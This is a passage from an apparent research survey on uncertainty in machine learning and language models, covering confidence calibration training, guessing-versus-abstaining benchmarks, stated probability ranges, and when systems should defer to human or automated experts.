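| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 34 | 47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.73 | 32 | 52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 14 | 31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 9 | 18 |

RLCR cut the error on math by more than half without lowering accuracy, but the model was still off by 31 points on general questions. C3RL, one of the other four methods, did less well. It left an error of 28 points on math and lowered the AUROC to 0.68.

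Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining error to how rarely the model stated low confidence before training. Three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, and it shifts the model toward a number in proportion to how often the model already states it. If "20%" appears in one answer in a thousand, even a large reward for it has almost no effect. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

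Wang and colleagues also report that the AUROC did not improve during RLCR training. This is hard to reconcile with their test results, where it rose from 0.72 to 0.82.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model is right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which still average 60% across all the answers. The developers then select equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practices stating low confidence as often as high. It learns confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

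The extra round reduced the average calibration error for all five reinforcement learning methods. Used on its own, however, it lowered the AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to state lower confidence but was worse at judging which answers warranted it.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Users often aren't shown a model's confidence, so it matters whether the model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs independent tests of AI models, argued that common benchmarks encourage guessing because they reward right answers and don't penalize wrong ones. Under that rule, even an answer with a 5% chance of being right raises a model's expected score.

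Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the company's own test, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. An answer with a probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing is better than declining only when p is above 50%.

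The test also measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate and computes it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes questions that a model answered correctly and measures the share of the remaining questions to which it gave a wrong answer. On the test's published ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

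Models with low guessing rates don't necessarily know more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same test, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a guessing rate of roughly two thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Together with its guessing rate, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 is better if a wrong answer does less than roughly half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better otherwise.

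Guessing rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The company revised the questions in October, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the Gemini models.

A model may have a high guessing rate because it is overconfident, or because it answers even when it estimates that it is probably wrong. The rate can't distinguish between these causes because it records only whether the model answered. In the second case, adding a confidence such as "30%" to the guess would let each user decide whether that was good enough.

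## Language models that state a range or a reason

When a language model labels a guess "30%", the user can decide whether to trust it, but can't tell what to do next without knowing why the model is unsure. A search would help if the model never learned the answer, and rephrasing the question would help if it has several good answers. Some researchers therefore want language models to state more than one number, or to explain in words what makes them unsure.

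### Prices and ranges

Yang and colleagues use two prompts, one for uncertainty in the question and one for the model's ignorance. Their example is a quiz question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with the options England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India. England and Wales hosted it together and both belong to the United Kingdom, so three of the four options are defensible.

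The betting prompt follows de Finetti's idea that a probability is a fair price for a bet. The model names the most it would pay for a ticket on each answer, where a ticket pays $1 if its answer is correct. The model must consider different readings of the question and set prices that add up to $1. The entropy of the prices is the first-order score, which is high when several tickets have similar prices.

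The range prompt asks for two probabilities per answer: the smallest the model considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities may not add up to more than 1, and the second-order score for the whole question is

1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

Suppose the only options are England and Wales. One model knows that they shared the tournament, and another knows nothing about cricket.

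| Model | Price of each ticket | Range for each answer | Entropy of prices (bits) | Range score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that both hosted | $0.50 | 45% to 55% | 1 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.1 |
| Knows nothing about cricket | $0.50 | 10% to 90% | 1 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.8 |

The range score is 1 minus the sum of the answers' lower probabilities. It is the share of belief that the model hasn't committed to any answer, which is also how Sensoy and colleagues interpret K/S in an evidential network. With more than two answers, the score can be larger than the width of any one range. If each of four answers has a range of 10% to 40%, every range is 30 points wide, but the score is 0.6. That equals the gap for the first two answers combined, since the chance that one of them is right could be anything from 20% to 80%. Yang and colleagues want the widest such gap over all groups of answers, but each added answer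 doubles the number of groups, so they use the score as an upper limit that is quick to compute.

The betting story doesn't quite fit ambiguous questions. If England and Wales are both correct, each ticket is worth $1, but the prompt requires the prices to add up to $1. It is better to read the prices as the way the model divides its belief among the answers than as real bets.

### A test with scrambled words

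Yang and colleagues tested whether the two scores respond to different things by giving GPT-5-mini a puzzle whose noise they could control. The model saw words paired with their scrambled versions and had to work out the rule and apply it to a new word. The rule replaced each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, then rotated the letters by one position. They also put random letters of the scrambled words in lower case, and ignored case when grading the answers.

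With 80 examples in the prompt, increasing the share of lower-case letters from 0% to 50% raised the betting score roughly in line with the noise, while the range for the model's answer stayed about as wide as before. With the noise fixed at 25%, the model made fewer errors as the number of examples rose from 0 to 80, and its range narrowed as the errors fell. Its ordinary stated confidence did not follow the improvement.

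A report of ignorance should narrow with more data and not widen with more noise, as these ranges did. The older evidential networks failed the first of these tests. But the puzzle makes both easy to pass, because the model can see the noise in the prompt as stray lower-case letters and can count the examples. A model that answers a history question from memory has no such record of how many relevant documents it saw in training.

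### Spotting wrong answers

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of several collections, running each test five times. They measured how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones, using the width of the range for the model's chosen answer rather than the score for the whole question. The table gives AUROCs for MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and for the unambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a set of factual queries.

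| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stated confidence | 0.859 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.669 |
| Single confidence, after listing four answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.670 |
| Width of stated range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.713 |
| Spread of probabilities over five runs | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.598 |

Stating a range made no real difference for GPT-5. The gain of 0.003 on MMLU-Pro is far smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.019 for a single confidence. For Gemini, the gain of 0.053 is about twice the standard deviation of either method. But more than half of that gain also appears when Gemini lists four candidate answers and then gives a single confidence. Considering alternatives seems to help Gemini whether or not it states a range.

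The width of a range may also give the same information as a single confidence estimate. A model that writes "90% to 95%" when it is sure and "40% to 70%" when it isn't will give wide ranges on the questions it gets wrong, but the midpoints would identify the same questions. Comparing how well the width and the midpoint of the same range predict errors would show whether the width adds anything, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

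Even a large gain would not show that the ranges are correct, because the AUROC depends only on their order. A user who reads "60% to 80%" and acts on the 60% needs the figures to be right. Yang and colleagues come closer to testing the figures by using reference distributions, which other researchers estimated from how often each answer appears with the question in a large body of text. The range score tended to be higher where the model's distribution was further from the reference. This still tests only the order of the scores, and the frequency of an answer in text is not the probability that it is true.

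*OpenEstimate*, a benchmark in which models state full probability distributions for real-world quantities, suggests that an honest range might have to be wide. Across six frontier models, it found that the stated distributions were about as informative as five samples of the underlying data. If the quantity were a coin's bias, that would be like having seen five flips. A model that knew so little would misstate its uncertainty by reporting "49% to 51%", even if its wider ranges reliably went with larger errors.

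### Learning the width from human forecasters

A developer can also train a model in how wide a range to give, instead of prompting for it, but the work on evidential learning showed that outcomes alone aren't enough to teach this. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the spread of human forecasts as a second source of training data.

Researchers trained a small language model to read a question and another model's forecast, then output a mixture of five Beta distributions. The training questions came from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, where they trade on outcomes. On 1,614 later questions, the small model lowered the average Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125. Training on outcomes alone had already lowered the score to 0.128, so most of the gain was ordinary recalibration. The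 human crowd scored 0.061.

Dai and colleagues also report that the variance of the distribution tracked forecasting errors better than the confidence that models stated in their own forecasts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the variance would track the errors even if the distribution's total count, S, were the same for every question. A Beta distribution with mean m has a variance of m(1 − m)/(S + 1), and a calibrated forecast of m has an expected Brier score of m(1 − m). With S fixed, both are larger for forecasts near 50% than for forecasts near 0% or 100%.

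In the human data, the Metaculus forecasts show how far people disagree, but for Polymarket the researchers had to use how much the price moved over time. Prices also move when news arrives, so a volatile market doesn't necessarily mean that traders were unsure of the right probability on any given day.

### Rewriting the question

An ensemble keeps the question fixed and varies the model. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do the reverse, because training several large language models costs too much:

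1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "This country refers to the US."
2. The model answers each clarified version several times.
3. Disagreement between the versions counts as risk due to ambiguity.
4. The average entropy that remains within each version counts as ignorance.

The formula is the entropy split with the two labels swapped. If two clarifications are equally likely and the model assigns probability 1 to a different president under each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all from ambiguity. If the model instead assigns probability 1/2 to each of those two names under both clarifications, the whole bit counts as ignorance.

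Hou and colleagues tested whether they could use the ambiguity term to identify ambiguous inputs to GPT-3.5. They used a set of ambiguous instructions they had built and questions from AmbigQA, such as one about the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country.

| Method | AUROC, questions | AUROC, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
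| Entropy of repeated answers | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Generated clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarifications supplied with the data | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The bottom two rows suggest that the hard part is thinking of the possible readings. Once the model has the right ones, its answers show fairly reliably whether they matter. Yang and colleagues found that, on newer models, their betting prices detected ambiguous questions better than generated clarifications did, for less than half the cost. But a system can show clarifications to the user, who can then pick the intended one.

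The method assumes that ambiguity is the only source of risk, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. "Will this fair coin land heads?" needs no clarification, so every version of the question gets the same 50% answer. The method counts this as 1 bit of ignorance, even though 50% is the correct probability. The method therefore suits factual questions much better than forecasts.

### Signals inside the model

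A model might also hold information about its own ignorance that its answers don't reveal. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for it in predictions of individual tokens in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be equally unsure what follows each text, but a larger model that knows more would be unsure only about the second.

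They used that difference to create labels. Wherever the small model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, they ran the same text through a much larger model. If the large model's prediction was nearly certain, the label was "knowable", and if it was about as uncertain as the small model's, the label was "unknowable". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal signals, to predict the label without access to the large model.

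With LLaMA models of 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles. The small model's entropy scored only 0.54, because the experimenters had selected tokens on which that entropy was similar. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites, so it had learned more than which words in an encyclopedia tend to be facts.

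These figures exclude tokens for which the large model's predictions were moderately uncertain. Including them lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to 75%. The labels are also limited by what the large model has learned, since a fact that neither model has learned counts as unknowable.

A second method needed no large model. The experimenters put a possible continuation into the prompt and checked whether the small model then repeated it. A model that lacks a fact should copy the hint, while one that knows there are many good continuations should not. Johnson and colleagues' paired labels rely on the same idea, but they train their model for the task, whereas the hint test relies on how a model behaves without that training. The AUROC was about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and close to 0.5, or chance, for the Pythia models. The probes are good evidence that some models internally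 distinguish lacking a fact from having many good continuations, but the hint test is too unreliable to extract that distinction.

### Putting the possible answers into words

Reporting such information in words is a separate skill. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model can describe the range of answers it would give if someone asked it the same question many times. A good summary might read "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille", if the model answers Paris about 75% of the time and sometimes answers Toulouse or Marseille.

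To score a summary, the researchers show it to a second model, which fills in a missing word in another of the first model's answers. They repeat this with 50 actual answers in place of the summary. The closer the two sets of predictions, the more faithful the summary. In a check on pairs of summaries, the complete one scored better than the slightly incomplete one 93% of the time.

None of the 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, could reliably summarize the range of their own possible answers unaided. Qwen2.5 72B scored 91 when it gave only its most likely answer, where lower is better, and 96 when it reasoned about the possibilities and then summarized them. Models trained to reason did no better, and fine-tuning a smaller model on 10,000 good summaries helped only on the questions it had trained on. Qwen2.5 72B improved to 85 when it was given ten of its own sampled answers to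 summarize.

The unaided summaries looked reasonable but did not closely reflect the model's actual answers. Qwen2.5 72B's summary offered several possibilities about two thirds of the time even when its sampled answers all agreed, and 85% of the time when they disagreed. A list of alternatives in a summary is therefore only weak evidence that the model's answers vary.

This seems to conflict with *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), which found that forcing DeepSeek R1-32B to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable. But a single confidence score only has to be lower when the model is likely to be wrong, while a summary has to name the particular answers the model would give. This difference also helps explain how Yang and colleagues' ranges can help spot errors without faithfully describing anything inside the model.

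Even a perfect summary would describe a first-order distribution. Unless the summary also gives the reason, "Paris or Marseille" could mean either that the model lacks the information to tell which is right or that "main city" is vague.

### Asking a question instead

In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue for abandoning the two-way split in conversations. They begin with the conflicting definitions of ignorance, but their main argument is about what happens when a model can ask for more information.

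Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The date varies by country, so no amount of training would settle the answer from those words alone, and the uncertainty looks like risk. But the model can ask "In which country?", and if the user answers, the uncertainty was reducible, like ignorance. If the user doesn't know or won't say, it becomes risk again. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci adopt a view from engineering that the labels only record which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

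Ambiguous requests are common. One study found that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous. In one test, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5 that is now several generations old, identified ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Sometimes even the task is unclear, as when a user pastes in a document without saying what to do with it.

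One proposal is that a model should ask the user for missing information, then explain any remaining doubt by saying which answers are possible, why it can't choose between them, and what would settle the matter. It should limit its questions, because a user may give up if there are too many. But a model that never asks must either cover every case in a long, vague answer or make an assumption without saying so.

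A defender of the split can reply that it was always relative to the available information, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman said. A conversation changes that information at every turn, so the split should be recalculated rather than dropped. The model also needs something like it to decide what to ask. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two release dates. If each date is right in a different country, asking the user for the country removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If only one date is right and the model can't tell which, knowing the user's country doesn't help, but a web search could remove the whole bit.

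Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci would probably accept much of this. They suggest choosing follow-up questions by mutual information, the quantity labeled ignorance in the entropy split, with the user's reply in place of the unknown probability. They object to sorting every doubt under two fixed labels, and the release dates support them. To act on a reducible doubt, the model also has to know whether the user or a search engine can reduce it.

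It is less clear that models can give the explanations these researchers ask for. The researchers warn that a list of possibilities must reflect what the model is actually unsure about, not just repeat lists common in its training data. The *SelfReflect* results show that this is a real danger. A model may write "it depends on the country" because people often write that about film releases, even when it is unsure because it can't recall the date.

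Another reply is that models could learn from records of past conversations when to ask the user for information, without any theory of uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci agree that this might work for standardized exchanges such as customer service, but note that a model that follows a learned pattern may ask for something the user has already provided. Either approach is difficult to test because most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single questions and answers. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of detailed benchmarks for interactive systems among the main obstacles.

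Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci make an exception for outputs that go to another program instead of a person. A program that must accept or reject an answer can compare a number with a threshold much more easily than it can interpret an explanation.

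## Whether a separate ignorance signal improves automatic deferral

A program that screens another model's answers usually compares one number with a threshold and sends answers that score below it to a person. Adding a second number to measure the model's ignorance complicates the rule, so it is worth doing only if it helps the program better choose which answers to send.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, whose work from 1957 *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) names as the origin of the subject. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and deferring costs c. Acting on an answer with a probability p of being right costs 1 − p on average, so the system should defer when

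p < 1 − c.

If the penalty for deferring is 0.2, the system acts on answers with a probability of being correct above 80% and defers the rest. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model then only has to determine whether the probability is above that threshold. The system acts on an answer whether its probability is 88% or 96%.

The penalty c for deferring has to include both the expert's time and the expert's mistakes. If the time adds 0.1 and the expert is right 95% of the time, c is 0.15 and the threshold is 85%. If the expert is right 60% of the time, c is 0.5 and the threshold drops to 50%. Chow's rule uses the same c for every case, which amounts to assuming that the expert is equally good at all of them.

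### Two scans at 60 percent

A deferral rule based only on a model's probability of being right must treat two cases with the same probability alike, even if a specialist would help with only one. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right about each of two scans, a correct answer is worth 1, and asking a specialist carries a penalty of 0.1. One scan is blurred, and the specialist would also be right 60% of the time. The other is sharp but shows a condition that was rare in the training data, and the specialist would be right 95% of the time. Deferring the blurred scan loses 0.1, while deferring the sharp one gains 0.95 − 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.25.

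The benefit of an ignorance signal depends on the mix of blurred and rare scans. If half of the scans at 60% are blurred and half are rare, deferring all of them gains 0.075 per scan, while deferring only the rare ones gains 0.125. A perfect ignorance signal therefore adds 0.05 per scan. With these figures, the most it can add for any mix is about 0.07, and it adds almost nothing if nearly all of these scans are of one kind.

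Ignorance is the right signal here because the specialist is assumed to know the true probabilities. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, give a version of the uncertainty split that uses error rates instead of entropy. Total uncertainty is the model's chance of being wrong, which is 0.40 for both scans. Ignorance is how much that chance would fall if the model knew the true probabilities, which is 0 for the blurred scan and 0.35 for the rare one. The gain from deferring to such a specialist is therefore the ignorance term minus the fee. If the specialist is instead never wrong, the gain is 0.40 minus the fee for either scan, and total uncertainty is the right signal.

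Real experts fit neither description, as two more cases show.

| Scan | Model's 60% reflects | Specialist right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Risk | 60% | −0.10 |
| Condition rare in the training data | Ignorance | 95% | +0.25 |
| Blurred, but the specialist has a blood test | Risk | 95% | +0.25 |
| New disease that nobody has studied | Ignorance | 60% | −0.10 |

A rule based on ignorance makes the wrong choice in the last two rows. The right choice in every row depends on whether the specialist beats the model by more than the fee.

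### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes two reasons for withholding a prediction: the input leaves the label open (ambiguity rejection), or the model had little or no similar training data (novelty rejection). Chow's rule, which withholds a prediction when the highest probability is too low, handles ambiguity well if the probabilities are right. But an ordinary network may give 99% to its best guess on an input unlike anything it has seen, and the rule would accept that guess. A separate novelty check catches such inputs whatever the stated probability.

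A Bayesian model has less need for a separate ignorance signal to catch unfamiliar cases, because its probabilities already move toward the middle when it lacks knowledge. The signal mainly helps such a model avoid deferring familiar cases that nobody could settle.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive a rule for deciding when a model should withhold a prediction. The rule compares the model's expected regret, which is the loss due to ignorance, with the penalty for withholding. They prove that this rule minimizes average regret plus the penalty for withheld predictions.

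In one example, a model learns a straight line from ten noisy points. Most of the inputs lie near 0, where the noise has a variance of 2.66. A rule that rejects inputs with a total uncertainty above 2 will reject inputs near 0 however much data the model gets. A rule that rejects only when ignorance exceeds 1 will generally accept them, since ten points are enough to estimate the line's height there with a variance of roughly 0.3. Far from the data, the estimate of the line becomes unreliable and ignorance rises.

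Whether a system should keep the noisy cases depends on what would happen to them otherwise. Little is lost by keeping them if they would go to a person with the same information. But if the alternative is to take no action, and mistakes do serious harm, acting on predictions that are little better than chance is risky.

### Training a model to predict the expert's advantage

An alternative approach trains the system on the expert's record instead of using an uncertainty estimate. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits David Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem of learning to defer, which includes human experts' decisions in the loss that the system minimizes. The usual training methods can't minimize that loss directly, so developers use a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss.

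The best-known surrogate comes from Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Each training example has an input, a correct label and the expert's answer. The classifier gets one extra output, "defer", and its outputs add up to 1. Training then works as follows:

1. On every example, the loss rewards the network for raising the output for the correct label.
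2. If the expert was also right, the loss rewards it for raising "defer" as well.
3. In use, the system defers when "defer" is the largest output.

Let e be the expert's chance of being right on an input. With unlimited data, the best output for each class is its probability divided by 1 + e, which leaves e/(1 + e) for "defer". The system therefore defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the system's best guess. For the blurred scan with no blood test, the top class and "defer" tie at 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. For the specialist with a blood test, the top class gets 0.6/1.95 = 0.31 and "defer" gets 0.95/1.95 = 0.49. Another setting changes the weight of the examples that the expert got right, which makes deferral more or less common.

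A network can't learn its own ignorance from data with one label per example, but it can learn the expert's accuracy, because each of the expert's answers either matches the label or doesn't. It can also find cases that an ignorance score misses, where the expert has information the network lacks.

This method needs a record of the expert's answers on many cases, and a new specialist or a new kind of scan makes that record a poor guide. The formula above assumes unlimited data, so it has no term for the network's ignorance, including its ignorance of which cases the expert handles well.

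Two later methods need less information about the experts. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reweights the possible labels by the expert's loss on each, then applies a rule like Chow's. The system therefore defers only when the labels are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert". *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, but it still needs a small assessment of each expert to decide who should get the ambiguous inputs. When data were scarce, it matched or beat learned deferral with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

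### Catching errors and catching unfamiliar inputs

Most experiments leave out the expert and test selective prediction, in which the model withholds its least certain answers and experimenters measure the error rate on the rest. Total uncertainty is the natural signal for this because it estimates the chance of an error from any cause. Using an ignorance score to choose which answers to withhold would keep the answers on the blurred scans, 40% of which are wrong.

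Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that a system should withhold the answers with the highest expected error first when deferral tests are summarized in the usual way, by averaging the error over every possible rate of withholding. The answers kept longest count at the most rates, so they should have the lowest expected error. The researchers also tested this with a random forest that predicts types of forest cover from map data. The figures are average error rates, so lower is better.

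| Signal for withholding answers | Based on error rates | Based on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.204 | 0.234 |
| Risk | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| Ignorance | 0.233 | 0.276 |

Total uncertainty did best in both columns. But switching from the error-rate formula to the entropy formula worsened results about as much as switching from total uncertainty to ignorance, so a developer who wants fewer errors should first check that the score matches the kind of loss they want to reduce.

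A test on language gave the same ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) classified texts on which human readers disagree. Total entropy detected the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.639 for the same model's ignorance score. This is expected for subjective texts, where much of the error comes from disagreement among readers.

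A separate ignorance signal is more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Total uncertainty is also high for familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as Malinin and Gales's noisy digits, so it produces false alarms. The formula used to measure ignorance also matters. When Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier used an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 to detect photographs of house numbers, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.872, while ignorance based on error rates had 0.776. The error-rate version is zero whenever the models agree on the top answer, even if one gives it 55% and another 99%, so it ignores differences in confidence that help identify unfamiliar inputs.

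The choice between total uncertainty and ignorance often makes little difference on familiar data. Paplhám and colleagues ranked methods by how well they avoided errors and again by how well they avoided regret, and on CIFAR-10H the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The rankings differed more when networks learned from the full spread of human labels instead of one label per image, and on one set of tree photographs the correlation was only 0.25. Such training also reduced the share of the loss due to regret, from a median of 59% to 37% across the data sets. As a model improves, then, there is less ignorance to find and more of the remaining errors are risk, so a rule that defers on total uncertainty sends people more cases that they can't settle either.

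An overall ignorance score also doesn't distinguish harmless confusions from dangerous ones. A model that can't tell two mild conditions apart may get the same score as one that can't tell a mild condition from a severe one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* therefore divides mutual information into approximate contributions from each class, so that a system can defer when the doubt concerns a class its developers have marked as critical.

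### Learned deferral on eye scans

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty scores on about 101,000 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. It measures accuracy on the images each system did not defer, giving equal weight to healthy and diseased eyes.

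Both learned methods did well at low deferral rates, but one got worse once it deferred more than about 15% of the images, and the other once it deferred more than about 40%. One of the two methods had learned a shortcut and deferred mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the cost setting caused large changes in how often the learned methods deferred, and each new setting required retraining.

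With three of the uncertainty scores, accuracy rose as the systems deferred more, as it should. One was the ordinary softmax probability. The other two measured disagreement among sampled networks. One sampled them from a Bayesian neural network, and the other, called SWAG, sampled them from around the path that training had taken. With dropout, which also measures disagreement, accuracy fell as the system deferred more.

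When the experimenters added noise to the images, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as expected, and the Bayesian network's scores were so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. This is some evidence that measuring disagreement helps on altered inputs, but dropout failed, so a signal described as measuring ignorance won't necessarily help. On photographs from a different camera, none of the classifiers was accurate enough to make deferral worth considering.

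The comparison disadvantages learned deferral more than it appears to. The losses that Wundram and Baumgartner describe use a general penalty for deferring rather than a specialist's answers, so the learned systems couldn't learn where a specialist does better. Accuracy on the remaining images also doesn't measure whether a specialist would get the deferred cases right. The study shows, on one data set, that these two methods are fragile as error detectors, but it doesn't test whether they can pick out the cases a specialist would handle better, which is the main reason for using them.

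### A robot with a fallible supervisor

A fairer test includes the outcome of each case after the system hands it over. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, using a simulated robot arm that follows instructions for household tasks. The robot handed cases to a supervisor, which was a second robot policy trained on more demonstrations. The supervisor succeeded about 80% of the time, while the robot's own policy succeeded 24% of the time at the start of the experiment and about 50% after extra training.

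For each score, the robot referred the highest-scoring starting situations to the supervisor. Keller and colleagues divided the resulting improvement over random referral by the improvement a perfect ranking would give. When success depends only on chance, the supervisor does no better than the robot, so identifying those situations does not improve the result.

| Score | Share of the possible improvement |
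|---|---|
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.52 |
| Distance from the training demonstrations (two versions) | 0.50 and 0.51 |
| Disagreement between two policies (four versions) | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| Entropy of one policy's actions | 0.29 |
| Entropy and perplexity of the language model inside the policy | −0.06 and −0.13 |

The best ignorance scores clearly beat the entropy scores, two of which were slightly worse than referring at random. With the better distance score, the robot could handle 30% of the situations itself and stay within two percentage points of the success rate the supervisor would have achieved alone. With the best disagreement score, it could handle 21%.

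This is the strongest evidence here for a separate ignorance signal, but it has two limits. First, counting the demonstrations for each task did as well as any learned score, so most of the benefit came from recognizing tasks that the robot had never practiced. Second, among situations within one task, the best score achieved only 0.11. Luck explains part of that low result, since even after the extra training, 44% of the variation in success was between repeated attempts at the same situation. When Keller and colleagues altered the inputs and used a supervisor trained to handle such changes, one distance score did better within tasks than policy disagreement.

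The entropy scores are also a poor proxy for total uncertainty. When a robot has several good ways to pick up a cup, its actions have high entropy even though it will probably succeed. The experiment didn't include a calibrated estimate of the chance of failure, which would have been a stronger baseline.

There are still few direct comparisons. None of these experiments compares a calibrated error probability, an ignorance score and a system trained on a real expert's answers by counting the mistakes that the model and expert make together.

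### Language models that escalate

On factual questions, nearly all of a language model's uncertainty is ignorance, so deferring based on total uncertainty should send much the same questions to a person or a stronger model as deferring based on ignorance alone. Stated confidence is often a poor input to any threshold, which is a more pressing problem. If a model states 90% or 95% for nearly everything, a threshold of 80% almost never triggers deferral, and a threshold of 93% divides the answers according to the model's phrasing habits. Wang and colleagues report that teaching models to use the whole range of confidence values improved both selective prediction and routing, the choice of which model should answer a question.

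Models' confidence ratings also leave out some of the information the models have. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-way judgments, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing. It used a ratio from psychology that divides how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones by how well it could, given the model's skill at the task. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence uses all the available information. All three models scored below 1 on all three tasks, and on one task Mistral-Medium used essentially two points of a five-point scale. Improving the single confidence rating would help with escalation before adding a second number would.

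Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need to know when to escalate as well as whether to. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reliable confidence estimates for each step do not guarantee a reliable estimate for the whole task. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the agent completes all ten correctly about 60% of the time. If the errors all occur in the same 5% of runs, it does so 95% of the time. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

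Lin and colleagues argue that developers should estimate how much intervening now would help, rather than the chance that the task will fail. A person's time is better spent on a moderately doubtful agent that is about to delete the wrong file than on one that will probably fail whatever anyone does. This benefit is the specialist's advantage over the model, except that it also depends on when the person intervenes. Past runs in which nobody intervened give little information about it, so developers would need to try interventions at different points and record what changed.

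## Whether the distinction helps human overseers

People respond to reported uncertainty less predictably than a program that applies the same threshold to every case. A doctor who learns that a model is only 60% sure because the condition was rare in its training data might order another test, stop trusting the model altogether or ignore the information. Reporting uncertainty may therefore improve a program's decisions without improving a person's, so researchers have to test it on people.

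### What a single figure does

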